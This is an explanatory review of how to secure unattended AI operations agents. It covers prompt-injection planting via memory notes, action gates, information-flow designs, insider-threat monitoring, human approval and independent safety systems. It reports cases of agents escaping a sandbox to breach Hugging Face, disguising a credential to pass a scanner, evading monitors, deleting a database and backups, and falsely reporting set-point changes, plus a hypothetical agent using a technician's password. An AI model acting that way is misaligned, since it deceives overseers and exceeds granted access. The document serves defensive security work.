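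The gate also lets the agent save the attacker's note, and intervenes only when an action follows. *AGENTWARD* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking memory as well, with a layer that can discard a suspicious note at the end of the session. That could stop an attack at the planting stage, but only if the layer flags the note as suspicious, whereas Maloyan and Namiot's gate requires only a record of who wrote it.

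### A closed vocabulary of commands

A simpler approach restricts what the model can express. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which a language model reads security alerts and proposes a response. The model can only choose one of six intents and supply an argument, such as the address to block; it cannot write a command. The intents are to block an address, kill a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user, or run a custom script from a prepared template.

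Conventional software then checks that the intent is on the list and that the argument has the right form, inserts the argument into a template for the machine's operating system, and scans the finished command for forbidden programs and characters. An attacker who controls the model can therefore influence the choice of intent and target, but cannot run an arbitrary command.

In a test, Koutidis and colleagues injected 54 alerts from three kinds of attack, and the model proposed 41 actions. It correctly proposed blocking the attacker's address in 36 cases. In one case it chose the right action but took the target from the wrong field, and the argument check would have rejected that command. In the other four it proposed blocking an address when it should have disabled a user account. The vocabulary of allowed actions includes blocking an address, so it would not prevent that mistake. The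 system required manual approval for all 41 actions and carried out none, so the test did not show how it would behave unattended.

The paper's best-known figures are for a separate component, a screening layer that uses a language model to look for injected text. Koutidis and colleagues tested it on 200 malicious inputs and 1,000 ordinary log lines. The layer raised recall, the share of malicious inputs caught, from 25.0% to 94.5% and wrongly blocked 0.1% of the ordinary lines. It still missed 11 malicious inputs, and an attacker can keep trying until something gets through. It also raised the median time per request from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds. These limits support OpenAI's advice that a company should never rely on an advisory check alone to prevent an effect that must not happen automatically.

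For a data centre, the vocabulary is the more useful component. "Restart service X" and "set hall Y to Z degrees" could cover much of the night's work, and the software could refuse any Z above 25. But checking the form of an argument cannot show that the target is correct. For example, the company's own database server has a valid address, but blocking it would cause an outage.

### Separating the plan from the data

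Another group of designs keeps untrusted text away from the model that makes decisions. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes the basic version, which the programmer Simon Willison named the dual-LLM pattern. A privileged model plans the work and calls the tools but never reads untrusted data, which goes instead to a quarantined model that returns values and has no tools.

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) makes its plan from the user's trusted request alone. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), an interpreter then tracks how each value depends on others and checks a policy at every tool call. Each value carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it, according to *SPA* (2026). A malicious email can still corrupt a summary, but it cannot add a step to the plan. However, the plan cannot depend on what the agent learns along the way, which seriously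 limits an agent that diagnoses faults.

Fides, the system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), is more flexible. It gives every piece of data an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and anything that mixes the two becomes untrusted. When a tool returns untrusted data, the planning model receives only a variable name, such as "email 1", which it can pass to another tool without reading the contents. The model can also open the variable, but then its whole context becomes untrusted and the software blocks consequential actions from that point on.

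As a compromise, the planner can send the quarantined model a yes-or-no question. A one-bit answer cannot contain an instruction, so a company might let the planner act on it.

Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with attacks hidden in the data. Attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent using GPT-4o, 21 times against Fides with its policy checks switched off, and never against Fides with them on. The checks follow fixed rules, so cleverer wording would not get an attack past them, provided the labels and policies are correct.

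A yes-or-no answer still gives an attacker some control. *PerMIT* (2026) illustrates this with an agent that fetches a vendor's payment history if the vendor's latest message concerns an overdue invoice. An attacker who writes that message decides whether the fetch happens, although none of the attacker's words appear in the command. A gate that tracks only the data inside commands will miss this. Maloyan and Namiot's gate catches it because it takes into account everything the model has read, but for the same reason it blocks more legitimate work.

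These designs also depend on the tools being trustworthy. *PACE* (2026) notes that an attacker may write a tool's description, which the planner reads when choosing what to call. Kolluri and colleagues exclude such attacks from the scope of their defence.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) addresses the same concern with a rule that designers can apply without tracking data. It lists three properties: the agent processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state or communicate externally. Until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session. If it needs all three, Meta requires supervision through human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

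An operations agent that reads customers' tickets and restarts servers has all three. Its owner could remove its access to the tickets, confine it to a test system or make it read-only. Meta admits that the rule fits some uses badly, such as background processes in which human approval is "disruptive or ineffective". Most work at an unstaffed site fits this description. The rule also depends on what counts as input, since a memory note can carry a stranger's text from one session into the next.

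### When nearly everything is untrusted

Critics of action gates can point out that an operations agent reads almost nothing but untrusted material. Customers write tickets, users can influence log lines, and many employees can edit a runbook. If the gate treats all of this as untrusted, almost every repair will have to wait until the owner wakes up and approves it. The company could relax the labels so that work can continue, but attackers could then use the same material to direct the agent's actions.

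The results for Fides partly support this objection. Without policy checks or attacks, the ordinary GPT-4o agent completed 98.8% of the banking tasks and 75% of the office tasks. With its checks on, Fides completed 52.5% and 59%. Some of the loss came from the model's mistakes with variables, but Costa and colleagues found that many banking tasks failed because they required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. An operations agent also does this when it follows a runbook.

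Kolluri and colleagues reply that this comparison is unfair because the ordinary agent completes more tasks only because nobody checks it. They argue that a careful company would require approval for every consequential action, as the six agencies led by ASD's ACSC advise for high-impact actions. The relevant measure is then how much an agent can finish when no approver is available. Kolluri and colleagues measured this on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini model and included Prudentia, their improved version of Fides.

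| Agent | When it needs approval | Tasks completed with no approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | Before every consequential action | 24.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels | When an action breaks the data policy | 35.5% |
| Fides | As above, but it can keep untrusted data hidden | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | As above, and it knows the policy when it plans | 59.1% |

By this measure, a gate more than doubles what an agent can do alone. The gate did not block all of the remaining two-fifths of the work, since the model failed at some of it.

 

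The tasks were also office work, and operations work may be harder to do without reading untrusted text. A nightly backup takes the same steps whatever the logs contain, so the planner doesn't need to read them, but the steps for diagnosing a slow service depend on what the agent finds.

Several proposals would reduce the number of blocked actions further:

- **Endorsing data once.** Prudentia can ask a person to vouch for a document instead of approving each action that follows from it. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email with ten jobs in it, which then needs one decision instead of ten. A manager could endorse the runbooks before going home, but not a ticket that arrives at midnight.
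- **Limiting the spread of labels.** Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that identifies which messages influenced a model's answer and generates the answer again from those alone. An unrelated ticket would then no longer mark the result as untrusted.
- **Recovering from a refusal.** *APPA* (2026) keeps strict labels but lets the agent recover when they block its path. It does not undo effects outside the agent, such as a restart that has already happened.
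- **Approving some actions in advance.** OpenAI would limit automated incident response to containment actions that people have approved beforehand and that have clear bounds. At night, the agent could isolate a faulty server and leave the repair until morning.

Kolluri and colleagues and *SPIDES* (2026), which applies similar controls to web-browsing agents, both assume in their experiments that a person asked to approve an action can tell a safe request from an unsafe one.

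### The example night with an action gate

At the data centre, the false maintenance notice arrives at 18:00 with the customer's source tag. When the agent tries to copy the instructions into its checklist, the gate refuses the file write because its source is untrusted. If the agent saves them as a memory note instead, the note keeps the customer's tag. At 03:00 the agent reads the note and tries to raise the set-point. The gate finds the customer among the sources and no approval from the owner, so it refuses the change and the hall stays cool. The company must have included set-point changes in the closed set, or the gate would refuse even adjustments by the company's own staff.

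An intruder on the server is a harder case. If the intruder edits the checklist without passing a checkpoint, the new text has no source tag, so the gate treats it as untrusted. But Maloyan and Namiot assume that the attacker does not fully control the machine, since such an attacker could rewrite the tags or switch off the gate. A thief with the agent's credential could also send a command straight to the cooling controller. OpenAI advises placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit, which here means a check at the controller.

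The gate can delay legitimate repairs even when nobody is attacking. Suppose a customer correctly reports at 01:00 that storage is slow. Once the agent has read the ticket, the gate blocks it from restarting the storage service until somebody approves at 08:00. With a design like Fides, a quarantined model could read the ticket and answer only whether it reports a storage fault. The planner could then check the servers' own measurements and restart the service if they confirmed the problem. An attacker could still send false reports to trigger needless checks, and might cause a restart by also slowing the storage with heavy traffic.

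The faulty sensor's reading gets past all of these designs because it comes from the company's own equipment, which is a trusted source, and raising the set-point is an ordinary command. Kolluri and colleagues state that such checks do not protect against a model's own mistakes. Unless the command also exceeds a fixed limit, the gate allows it and the hall warms up, even though every source is recorded correctly.

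## The case for treating the agent as a possible insider

The action gate that lets the faulty sensor's command through also trusts the agent, because nobody has listed the agent as a possible source of harm. Some security researchers think it belongs on that list, along with the customer with a ticket and the intruder with a stolen password. An insider threat is someone who can do harm with access that the organisation gave them for their work. An operations agent could become one if an attacker hijacks it, or if it pursues its assigned task by forbidden means, such as using a technician's password to finish a repair.

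Permissions and gates limit which commands the agent can carry out. A defender who treats the agent as a possible insider assumes some harmful commands will get through anyway, and so also plans how to detect them and stop the agent.

### An insider's access at an outsider's scale

According to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an attacker who influences an agent gains a capable actor that is already inside the network, often with wide permissions, and whose activity there arouses no suspicion. An ordinary intruder usually has to send instructions to the software they have planted, and defenders can look for that traffic. A hijacked agent may be able to choose its own next steps, which would leave no such traffic to find.

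Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argues in a blog post that agents combine "the hard parts of both" insider and outsider threats. An agent receives broad access, as an employee does, but agents can also act, as outsiders can, on a scale that overwhelms the labour-intensive methods companies use to watch their staff. Security frameworks often assume either many users with few rights or a few trusted people with many rights, and a fleet of operations agents fits neither assumption.

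Most of this analysis assumes that someone is directing the agent, for example a criminal gang, a state, a dishonest employee or another AI system. But Gekker and colleagues note that nearly all of the resulting work would also help if a model began attacking on its own. In either case, the defender needs to know what the agent did and be able to stop it. A company can therefore treat the agent as a possible insider without deciding whether a model would ever turn against its owner.

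This is expert judgement, not an experimental result. The priorities came from a workshop of 14 specialists, and individual experts then wrote the analysis of each one. Threat modelling of AI attacks on host infrastructure ranked fifth for cost-effectiveness but did not make the top ten for importance. The cost-effectiveness score favours topics that need little effort and have few people working on them. Several authors work for companies that sell AI security testing or agent monitoring. The paper discloses this, and RAND, a research institute that employs some of the other authors, had independent reviewers check for bias.

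### How an agent differs from a human insider

A dishonest technician who wants to change the settings on fifty servers needs time and may lose their nerve. An agent can work much faster and, as Gekker and colleagues point out, run thousands of probes in parallel without tiring. A weekly log review might catch the technician partway through, but the agent would have finished long before the review.

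The technician would also take a risk by recruiting an accomplice, but an agent can run as many coordinated copies. Text that deceives one copy will probably deceive the rest, so a company that uses the same agent at ten sites could have the same problem at all ten on the same night.

When a technician logs in at 03:00, a security team has reason to ask why, but an operations agent ordinarily works at that hour, so the team loses this warning sign.

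Deterrence hardly applies to an AI agent. A person may refrain from sabotage for fear of dismissal or prison, but nobody can fine or imprison a model. Its owner can switch it off and its developer can retrain it, but removing one bad agent doesn't necessarily discourage the next. Testing before deployment takes the place of background checks, with the advantage that a result for one copy is evidence about every copy. However, test conditions never perfectly match actual use, as OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) acknowledges.

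Some differences between an agent and a human insider favour the defender. An agent cannot plug in a USB device, follow someone through a secure door or read a password in a notebook without a person's help, and an unstaffed site has nobody to ask. A company can also record an agent far more fully than an employee, because the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls all pass through software. But reading those records is harder, and Gekker and colleagues expect that people will be unable to observe a substantial fraction of what fast and numerous agents do. Other software will therefore have to do most of the reading.

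### What each layer of monitoring can reveal

Each kind of record captures part of an agent's activity and misses something else.

| Layer | What it captures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | Commands sent through the agent's official tools, with their results | What a script does after the agent has started it |
| Network traffic | Which machines communicate, when and how much | A harmful command to a machine that the agent contacts every night |
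| Credential use | Which account logged in, from where and to which service | Misuse of the agent's own valid account |
| Configuration changes | Differences between current and approved settings | Actions that change no settings, such as copying data |
| Written reasoning | The text in which the model works through a task | Anything the model leaves out of that text |
| A second model's judgement | Whether a whole sequence of actions makes sense for the task | Errors that both models make |

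In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The case illustrates how the layers differ. According to OpenAI, in the weeks before the break-in, a security tool detected a scan for open network ports, and responders later found an unauthorised user and altered configuration on a shared software server. Many workloads used the same credential for that server, so a login record alone could hardly have identified the agent responsible.

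Even a complete list of tool calls may not reveal that steps that look harmless individually are unsafe in combination. OpenAI describes an internal case in which a scanner blocked a credential that a long-running model was trying to use. The model then disguised the credential so the scanner wouldn't recognise it, and this purpose appeared in its written reasoning.

A defender cannot count on an agent's written reasoning to reveal misconduct. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers instructed it to. OpenAI also found Astra better behaved overall, but concluded that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its written reasoning.

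### Records and monitors that the agent cannot influence

As with ordinary access controls, the logs belong on a machine that the agent cannot alter. The software that executes each command should write them, since the agent's own reports can be false. The logging machine also needs an administrator account separate from the main network's, or an agent that gains wider rights on that network could reach the logs. Gekker and colleagues would also use formal verification, a mathematical proof that software meets its specification, to guarantee that the logs are complete and unaltered.

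The monitor that reads these records can fail together with the agent. If it reads the customer's ticket, the false maintenance notice may mislead it as well. If it reads the same faulty sensor, it will classify the agent's decision as reasonable. If it runs on the same server, a single crash or intruder can disable both.

Many companies require two people to approve a sensitive change, which works because two people know different things and tend to make different mistakes. Agents trained on similar data are likely to share blind spots, so Gekker and colleagues advise against using one agent's review of another as a primary safeguard. They consider human review, hardware-enforced limits and formal verification more independent. A reviewing model from a different developer would probably help somewhat, although developers train on much of the same public text.

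An independent monitor that never reads tickets cannot be deceived by them, but it also cannot tell whether a complaint justified a restart. One compromise is to run two monitors, one that reads only commands, targets and measurements from separate sensors, and another that reads everything the agent read. Either can pause the agent, but neither can grant it extra permissions, so an attacker gains little by convincing the second monitor that nothing is wrong.

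### What OpenAI says it now does

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes two routes to severe cyber harm: malicious people using the model, and the model taking unauthorised actions without any malicious user. It applies the second route to both internal development and customers' use.

OpenAI expanded its monitoring in stages. In July it reported that it had paused internal access to the long-running model and restored it only after adding a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced monitoring of every agentic use of Astra, including training and evaluation, with a security response to interrupt high-risk activity.

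OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, describes a monitoring system. Activation classifiers, detectors that inspect the model's internal activity, run on every token (a word or piece of a word) the model produces. The classifiers pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine tool actions, available reasoning and the full sequence of activity. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

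OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity. It also admits that its earlier monitoring did not cover some training runs and some other model uses that involved tools.

OpenAI says it monitors all customer use of Astra with tools and automatically stops potentially unauthorised activity. A person using ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may get the chance to review a paused action. When a company's own software calls the model through OpenAI's programming interface, the task simply stops. An unattended operations agent would normally run this way, so a false alarm could leave a repair half finished until morning. OpenAI warns that its checks may interrupt legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks.

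These are the company's own descriptions of its safeguards, which still leave work for the data centre's owner. OpenAI can inspect the model's internal activity, which a customer renting the model normally cannot. But OpenAI does not have the site's maintenance calendar or an independent temperature reading unless the agent happens to load them. OpenAI also expects models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models, which makes shared blind spots a more pressing problem.

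OpenAI's earlier monitor for its internal coding agents reviewed actions after they had happened. SecurityBrief, a technology news site, reports that faster processing could eventually allow checks before the agents act.

### Faults and intentions

Many engineers would object that this approach confuses faults with intentions. A technician who sabotages the cooling has a motive, such as money or a grudge, whereas a model that misreads a checklist has a defect. If a company calls the defect an insider threat, its staff may look for malice when they should be rewriting an ambiguous instruction or repairing a weak sandbox. Accounts of the Hugging Face break-in lend this objection some support. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said the models were only trying to solve an evaluation, and Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break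 things".

Supporters of the insider view can reply that a threat model has to cover only what the agent can do and what it can reach. Hugging Face contained the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. That response would have been necessary even if nobody had meant any harm. Security teams already plan for careless employees as well as dishonest ones.

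The objection does identify a real difference between faults and adversaries, though. Engineers can often treat faults as independent, so a spare sensor helps because two sensors rarely fail in the same way at once. An adversary, however, looks for another route when the first one closes. It therefore matters what an agent does when something blocks it. OpenAI writes that its previous models would stop and return to the user when they met a restriction, while the long-running model often kept trying. An agent that persists calls for defences designed against an adversary, even if its only aim is to finish the task. Ordinary fault analysis is enough for a narrow model that forecasts temperatures, because it cannot look for another route.

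### The example night with the agent under suspicion

Suppose the data centre's owner adds a recorder and a monitor on a separate machine. The recorder collects tool calls, logins and configuration changes. The monitor compares these records with one another and with readings from the servers' internal temperature sensors, which the agent does not use.

After the ticket arrives at 18:00, the record shows that the agent read a complaint about slow storage and then scheduled a change to the cooling. The monitor can flag that mismatch nine hours before the job runs. If an intruder edits the checklist instead, the file changes without a matching tool call from the agent. If a thief uses the agent's credential from elsewhere, the login comes from an unfamiliar machine.

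The faulty sensor leaves no such trace, because the agent's commands and reasoning are consistent with what it read. So the monitor depends on its separate measurements, which show the servers getting hotter while the agent's sensor still reads cold.

Treating the agent as a possible insider also helps with attacks that the other defences could miss. In one scenario, the company has asked the agent to reduce power use, but the controller rejects the agent's request for a set-point above 25 °C. The agent finds a technician's password in an old configuration file, logs in as the technician and makes the change. The technician's account has permission to do this, and a gate that monitors only the agent's official tools may never receive the command. The login record still shows the technician's account in use at 03:00 from the agent's machine.

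In any of these cases the monitor can suspend the agent's account without waiting for a person. If the set-point has already changed, suspending the account does not restore it, and the hall keeps warming until somebody answers the alarm or separate equipment brings the temperature down.

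## The case for human approval and independent safety systems

Permissions, gates and monitors make a harmful command less likely to take effect, but nobody can guarantee that they will stop every one. On the fourth view of unattended operation, the owner should therefore consider what a wrong command could do, and require a person's approval if the effects would be severe or impossible to undo. For harm that develops when nobody is there, a simple system that does not depend on the agent must be able to force the equipment into a safe state, in which it can be left alone without causing harm.

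IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* reports a case that illustrates the argument for human approval. An agent at PocketOS, which makes software for automotive businesses, ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted a production database and its backups. The chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without confirmation. Requiring confirmation would have held the command until a person approved it, whatever led the agent to propose it.

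The argument for a separate safety system rests on simple arithmetic. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an agent sends a dangerous cooling command on one night in 100, and that a separate thermostat fails to act one time in 1,000. If the two failures are independent:

P(harm) = P(dangerous command) × P(thermostat fails) = 1/100 × 1/1,000 = 1/100,000

The agent and the thermostat, which does not use a language model, would then both fail on about one night in 270 years. But multiplying their failure rates is valid only if nothing causes both failures at once, and an intruder who can reach both systems could make them fail together.

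### What the December 2025 guidance lets AI decide

The fourth and last principle in the OT guidance from CISA and its eight partner agencies covers oversight and failsafe practices. It starts from the position that "humans are responsible for functional safety", meaning physical safety around equipment that can injure people or damage property.

For oversight, the agencies ask owners to list every AI component and whatever relies on it, and to log inputs and outputs. The logs should identify the AI separately from ordinary users and machines. Owners should also define a known good state, or thresholds for safe behaviour. If the AI only makes recommendations, engineers can put them through their existing process for approving changes. If it updates control logic, the agencies want points at which a person can intervene, based on safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes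 of state.

Under the same principle, the AI should also "fail gracefully", without disrupting critical operations. Adding AI to a plant inevitably creates new ways for the plant to fail, so operators should cover these in their safety and incident procedures, including how to bypass or replace the AI.

Other parts of the document limit AI's authority. The strictest limit is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for OT, because they may be unreliable and can invent false information. The agencies also advise limiting active control without a human in the loop. They want a failsafe that reverts to traditional automation or manual operation, and thresholds for going back to non-AI systems.

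"Limit" is weaker than "forbid", so an owner could reasonably let an agent move a set-point within a narrow band without letting it decide what temperature is too high. The guidance is voluntary and leaves owners to work out the thresholds for their own plants.

### Limits on each command

Engineers can begin with limits in the software that carries commands to the equipment. In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) tested such limits on a working air-handling plant at a Korean research institute. Language-model agents could change the plant's set-points only through one piece of code. It checked whether the agent was allowed to change that set-point, whether the value was within range, and whether a person had recently made a change. It then applied limits on the size of each step, the total change per hour and overall, and the time between changes. If a command passed, the code wrote the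 new value, read it back and recorded the result.

In 14 live runs, 61 commands reached this code, and it refused 25 of them. Fifteen named a set-point that the run did not allow, nine exceeded the limit on total change, and one took too large a step. Many of the refused commands were sensible. Joo and Kim had not told the agents which set-point they could use, and 11 of the refused commands concerned the chilled water, which the plant's documentation recommends adjusting together with the supply air. The agents still brought the temperature or humidity into the target band in 12 runs. The limits therefore left room for useful work, although nobody tried to attack the system in these runs.

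The agents' own reports were less reliable. In at least four runs, they reported set-point changes that they had not made. One agent reported five changes over more than three hours in which it issued no commands, and when it saw that the set-point had not moved, it attributed this to the plant. An owner who relied only on its messages the next morning would have had a false account of what happened overnight.

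Small, reversible steps help only if the system waits long enough to measure their effects. In Joo and Kim's plant, the chamber temperature responded to a new set-point with a time constant of about three hours. In a simple model of such a response, the share of the eventual change that appears within t hours is 1 − e^(−t/3), or about 28% after one hour. An agent that made a change every hour could take several harmless-looking steps before the first had shown most of its effect. A limit on the total change keeps these steps from adding up too far.

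### Interlocks, watchdogs and fallback control

An interlock is a fixed rule that blocks an action while a dangerous condition exists, such as starting a heater with no air flowing over it. In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026), an agent operates a laboratory machine that builds mirrors from thin films. The agent's commands pass through the same interlocks as commands from the operators' control panels, so the same rules block both. According to the paper, nobody has tested this safety layer against deliberate attempts to break it. The layer also has no model of how the films form, so it can protect the machine while the agent makes a bad mirror.

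A watchdog timer puts the equipment into a chosen state when the agent's sign-of-life signal stops. This covers a crashed server or a broken connection, but not a hijacked agent that keeps sending the signal.

When the watchdog acts, something else has to run the equipment. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe an early example from Google's data centres, where neural networks chose new cooling settings every five minutes. A local control system checked each instruction against its own constraints before carrying it out. If the AI violated a safety constraint, control passed automatically and smoothly to a neutral state. Operators could also switch from AI control to conventional rules at any time.

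The company reports that the system saved about 30% of cooling energy on average, even though its engineers had deliberately confined it to a narrow operating range. But it was a narrow model, and operators supervised it.

In later trials, described in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane reported savings of about 9% and 13% at two other sites. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the learning system adjusted the targets of a trusted controller rather than driving the plant directly. The trusted controller can therefore keep the plant running if the learning system stops.

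Researchers differ on how close a language model should come to the equipment. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) argues that the model should never have the authority to execute anything. In its design, a validator checks every proposal the model makes, and if the validator rejects one, a fallback designed in advance by engineers takes over. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of control systems, accepts that the model may one day work nearer the equipment, as long as a fast, certified component such as a safety filter still provides the formal guarantee.

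Few published systems for buildings are advanced enough to test these ideas in daily use. Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, reviewed 66 studies of language models in heating, ventilation and air conditioning. They judged none ready for industry to adopt now, three close to ready and 63 suitable only for research. Their minimum requirements for any use include hard-coded safety limits outside the model, a fallback that works without the model, and human review of outputs that affect safety. Only one person coded the studies. The review also excluded preprints and vendors' own accounts, so it provides little evidence about what companies run privately.

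### The cooling system, with numbers

Suppose the data centre's normal set-point is 23 °C and the false maintenance notice specifies 29 °C. All settings below are illustrative.

| Safeguard | Illustrative setting | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | The controller accepts 22 to 25 °C | It rejects 29 °C |
| Staged change | 0.5 °C per step, one step an hour, 1 °C in total per night | The agent alone cannot go above 24 °C |
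| Expiring approval | A person allows 25 °C until 05:00 | At 05:00 the set-point returns to 23 °C unless somebody renews the approval |
| Interlock | At least two cooling units must run | The agent cannot switch off too many units |
| Watchdog and fallback | 70 minutes without a signal from the agent | The controller returns to 23 °C and ignores the agent until a person restores its access |
| Independent thermostat | 30 °C on its own sensors | All cooling units run at full power, and the agent loses control of them |
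| Last resort | 35 °C on the same separate sensors | The servers shut down in a planned order |

The controller refuses the request at 03:00. If the agent tries smaller steps, it can reach 23.5 °C at 03:00 and 24 °C at 04:00, which uses up its allowance. A thief with the agent's credential faces the same limits, as long as the controller itself enforces them.

The faulty sensor shows why the thermostat needs sensors of its own. If the main sensor reads 8 °C too low and the agent has raised the set-point to 24 °C, the controller will let the hall warm towards an actual temperature of 32 °C. Returning to the normal set-point would still let the hall reach 31 °C, because the controller would be using the same bad sensor. The thermostat does not rely on that sensor and runs the cooling at full power once the hall reaches 30 °C, which wastes some electricity until the morning.

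An expiring approval also ends if people forget to revoke it. If an engineer allows 25 °C for a repair and goes to bed, the extra authority ends without any action from the engineer or the agent. Without an expiry time, a temporary exception could last for months.

Whether an on-call engineer can replace the thermostat depends on how fast the hall warms. The engineer is in time only if:

t_notice + t_respond < (T_max − T_now) / r

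Here T_max is the highest temperature the owner will accept, T_now is the current temperature, and r is the rate of warming. Suppose the cooling fails completely at 23 °C and the hall warms by 1 °C a minute. It will reach a limit of 35 °C in 12 minutes, so an engineer who needs 20 minutes to wake up and log in will be too late. At 0.1 °C a minute, the engineer would have two hours, which is enough time.

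People may also need time to decide. In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), the security researcher Florian Roth points out that an alert can arrive within seconds, but deciding to take a production system offline may still require an hour. In this example, an hour is short enough only if the hall warms by less than 0.2 °C a minute.

Requiring approval also slows the agent and burdens staff. Google's operators asked for direct AI control because carrying out the earlier system's recommendations took too much effort and supervision. If an owner demands approval for every half-degree change, the agent will achieve little overnight and keep the engineer awake. The case for approval is much stronger for deleting backups or turning off a protective device, where a few hours' delay usually does less harm than a mistake. Approval also depends on the person examining the request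 properly, which may not happen.

### When stopping is itself the harm

A fuel valve often has a simple safe state, which is closed. Safety controllers can put their outputs into a known safe state when they lose power, according to *TRISIS Malware* (2017), a report by the industrial security company Dragos. The safe state for the data centre's cooling is almost as simple to choose, since running it at full power for one night does little harm.

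A safe state is much harder to name for a service that people depend on. Opening a breaker may protect a power line but leave a town without electricity. Disconnecting a hospital's network may cut off an intruder, but also the doctors who need test results. A cloud provider that stops a suspicious agent halfway through moving a database may leave customers with neither the old copy nor the new one.

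According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*, CISA's CI Fortify initiative calls for operators to prepare to disconnect their OT from business and outside networks and keep essential services running in isolation for weeks or months. Operators should also rehearse changing to manual operation in case isolation fails. For these services, the safe state is a reduced form of operation, which takes far more preparation than an off switch. Duncan Greatwood, who runs the security company Xage, warned that isolation would not be enough if the intruder was already inside.

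An attacker can also use the safety system to shut down the plant. Dragos considered this the most likely attack on such equipment, because it requires less knowledge of the plant than causing physical damage. The attacker could make the safety system detect a danger that does not exist. Even an unexplained change in its settings might be enough, because operators would probably reduce or stop production while they investigated.

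At the data centre, somebody who wanted an outage could try to make the separate sensors read 35 °C. The owner could install three sensors and require two of them to agree. If each gives a false alarm with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a false shutdown is:

P(false shutdown) = 3p² − 2p³

For p = 1/100, this is about 3 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 100 for a single sensor. The controllers that Dragos examined use a similar vote among three processors, but all three run the same logic. The vote therefore protects against a random fault in one processor, but not against an attacker who changes the logic in all three. The owner can also make a false alarm less disruptive by running the cooling at full power first and then shutting down the least important servers before the others.

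### Triton and the loss of separation

The strongest evidence against relying on safety systems is a 2017 attack on a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), the intruders moved through the business and control networks to the safety system and installed the Triton malware on its controllers. The US government attributes the malware to a Russian state research institute. Stuxnet had already damaged industrial equipment, but Triton gave the intruders complete remote control of the devices meant to shut the plant down in an emergency.

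The US Department of Justice says a fault caused by the malware led the safety system to start two automatic emergency shutdowns. The FBI traces this to bugs in Triton, and the investigation that followed revealed the intruders. Threatpost, drawing on reporting by E&E News, describes the engineers on the weekend shift as oblivious when the shutdown systems activated. The plant reached a safe state partly because the attackers had made a mistake.

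Triton undermines the case for multiplying the small failure probabilities of control and safety systems, because an intruder with access to both the control and safety networks could push the plant into danger and also disable the equipment that should respond. If someone hijacked an operations agent at such a site, a safety system within the agent's reach would offer much less protection than the multiplied probabilities suggest.

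Defenders of independent safety systems reply that this one was no longer independent. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* reports that the plant had connected it to the operations network, against recommended practice. Somebody had also left a physical key on the controller in the "program" position, which permits changes to its logic. Dragos initially found that the malware did not rely on an inherent flaw in the product. The manufacturer, Schneider Electric, later said that the attack had used a previously unknown flaw, according to Dark Reading's *Schneider Electric*. The attackers still needed access to the safety network, control of a workstation on it and the key in the "program" position.

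The reply is convincing about what went wrong, but it makes safety depend on keeping the safety system separate, which companies find inconvenient. A shared network saves wiring and lets operators see the safety readings on their usual screens. Dragos warned that plants often have more of these connections than their operators realise. An operations agent adds another reason to connect the systems, because it could diagnose faults better with the safety system's data.

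A one-way gateway can supply that data without allowing commands back in. The FBI recommends one, along with isolated networks, locked cabinets and an alarm whenever the key is in the program position. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security also recommends removing the key and securing it. More recently, the US National Security Agency advised owners to assume that an adversary may already be inside the network, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*.

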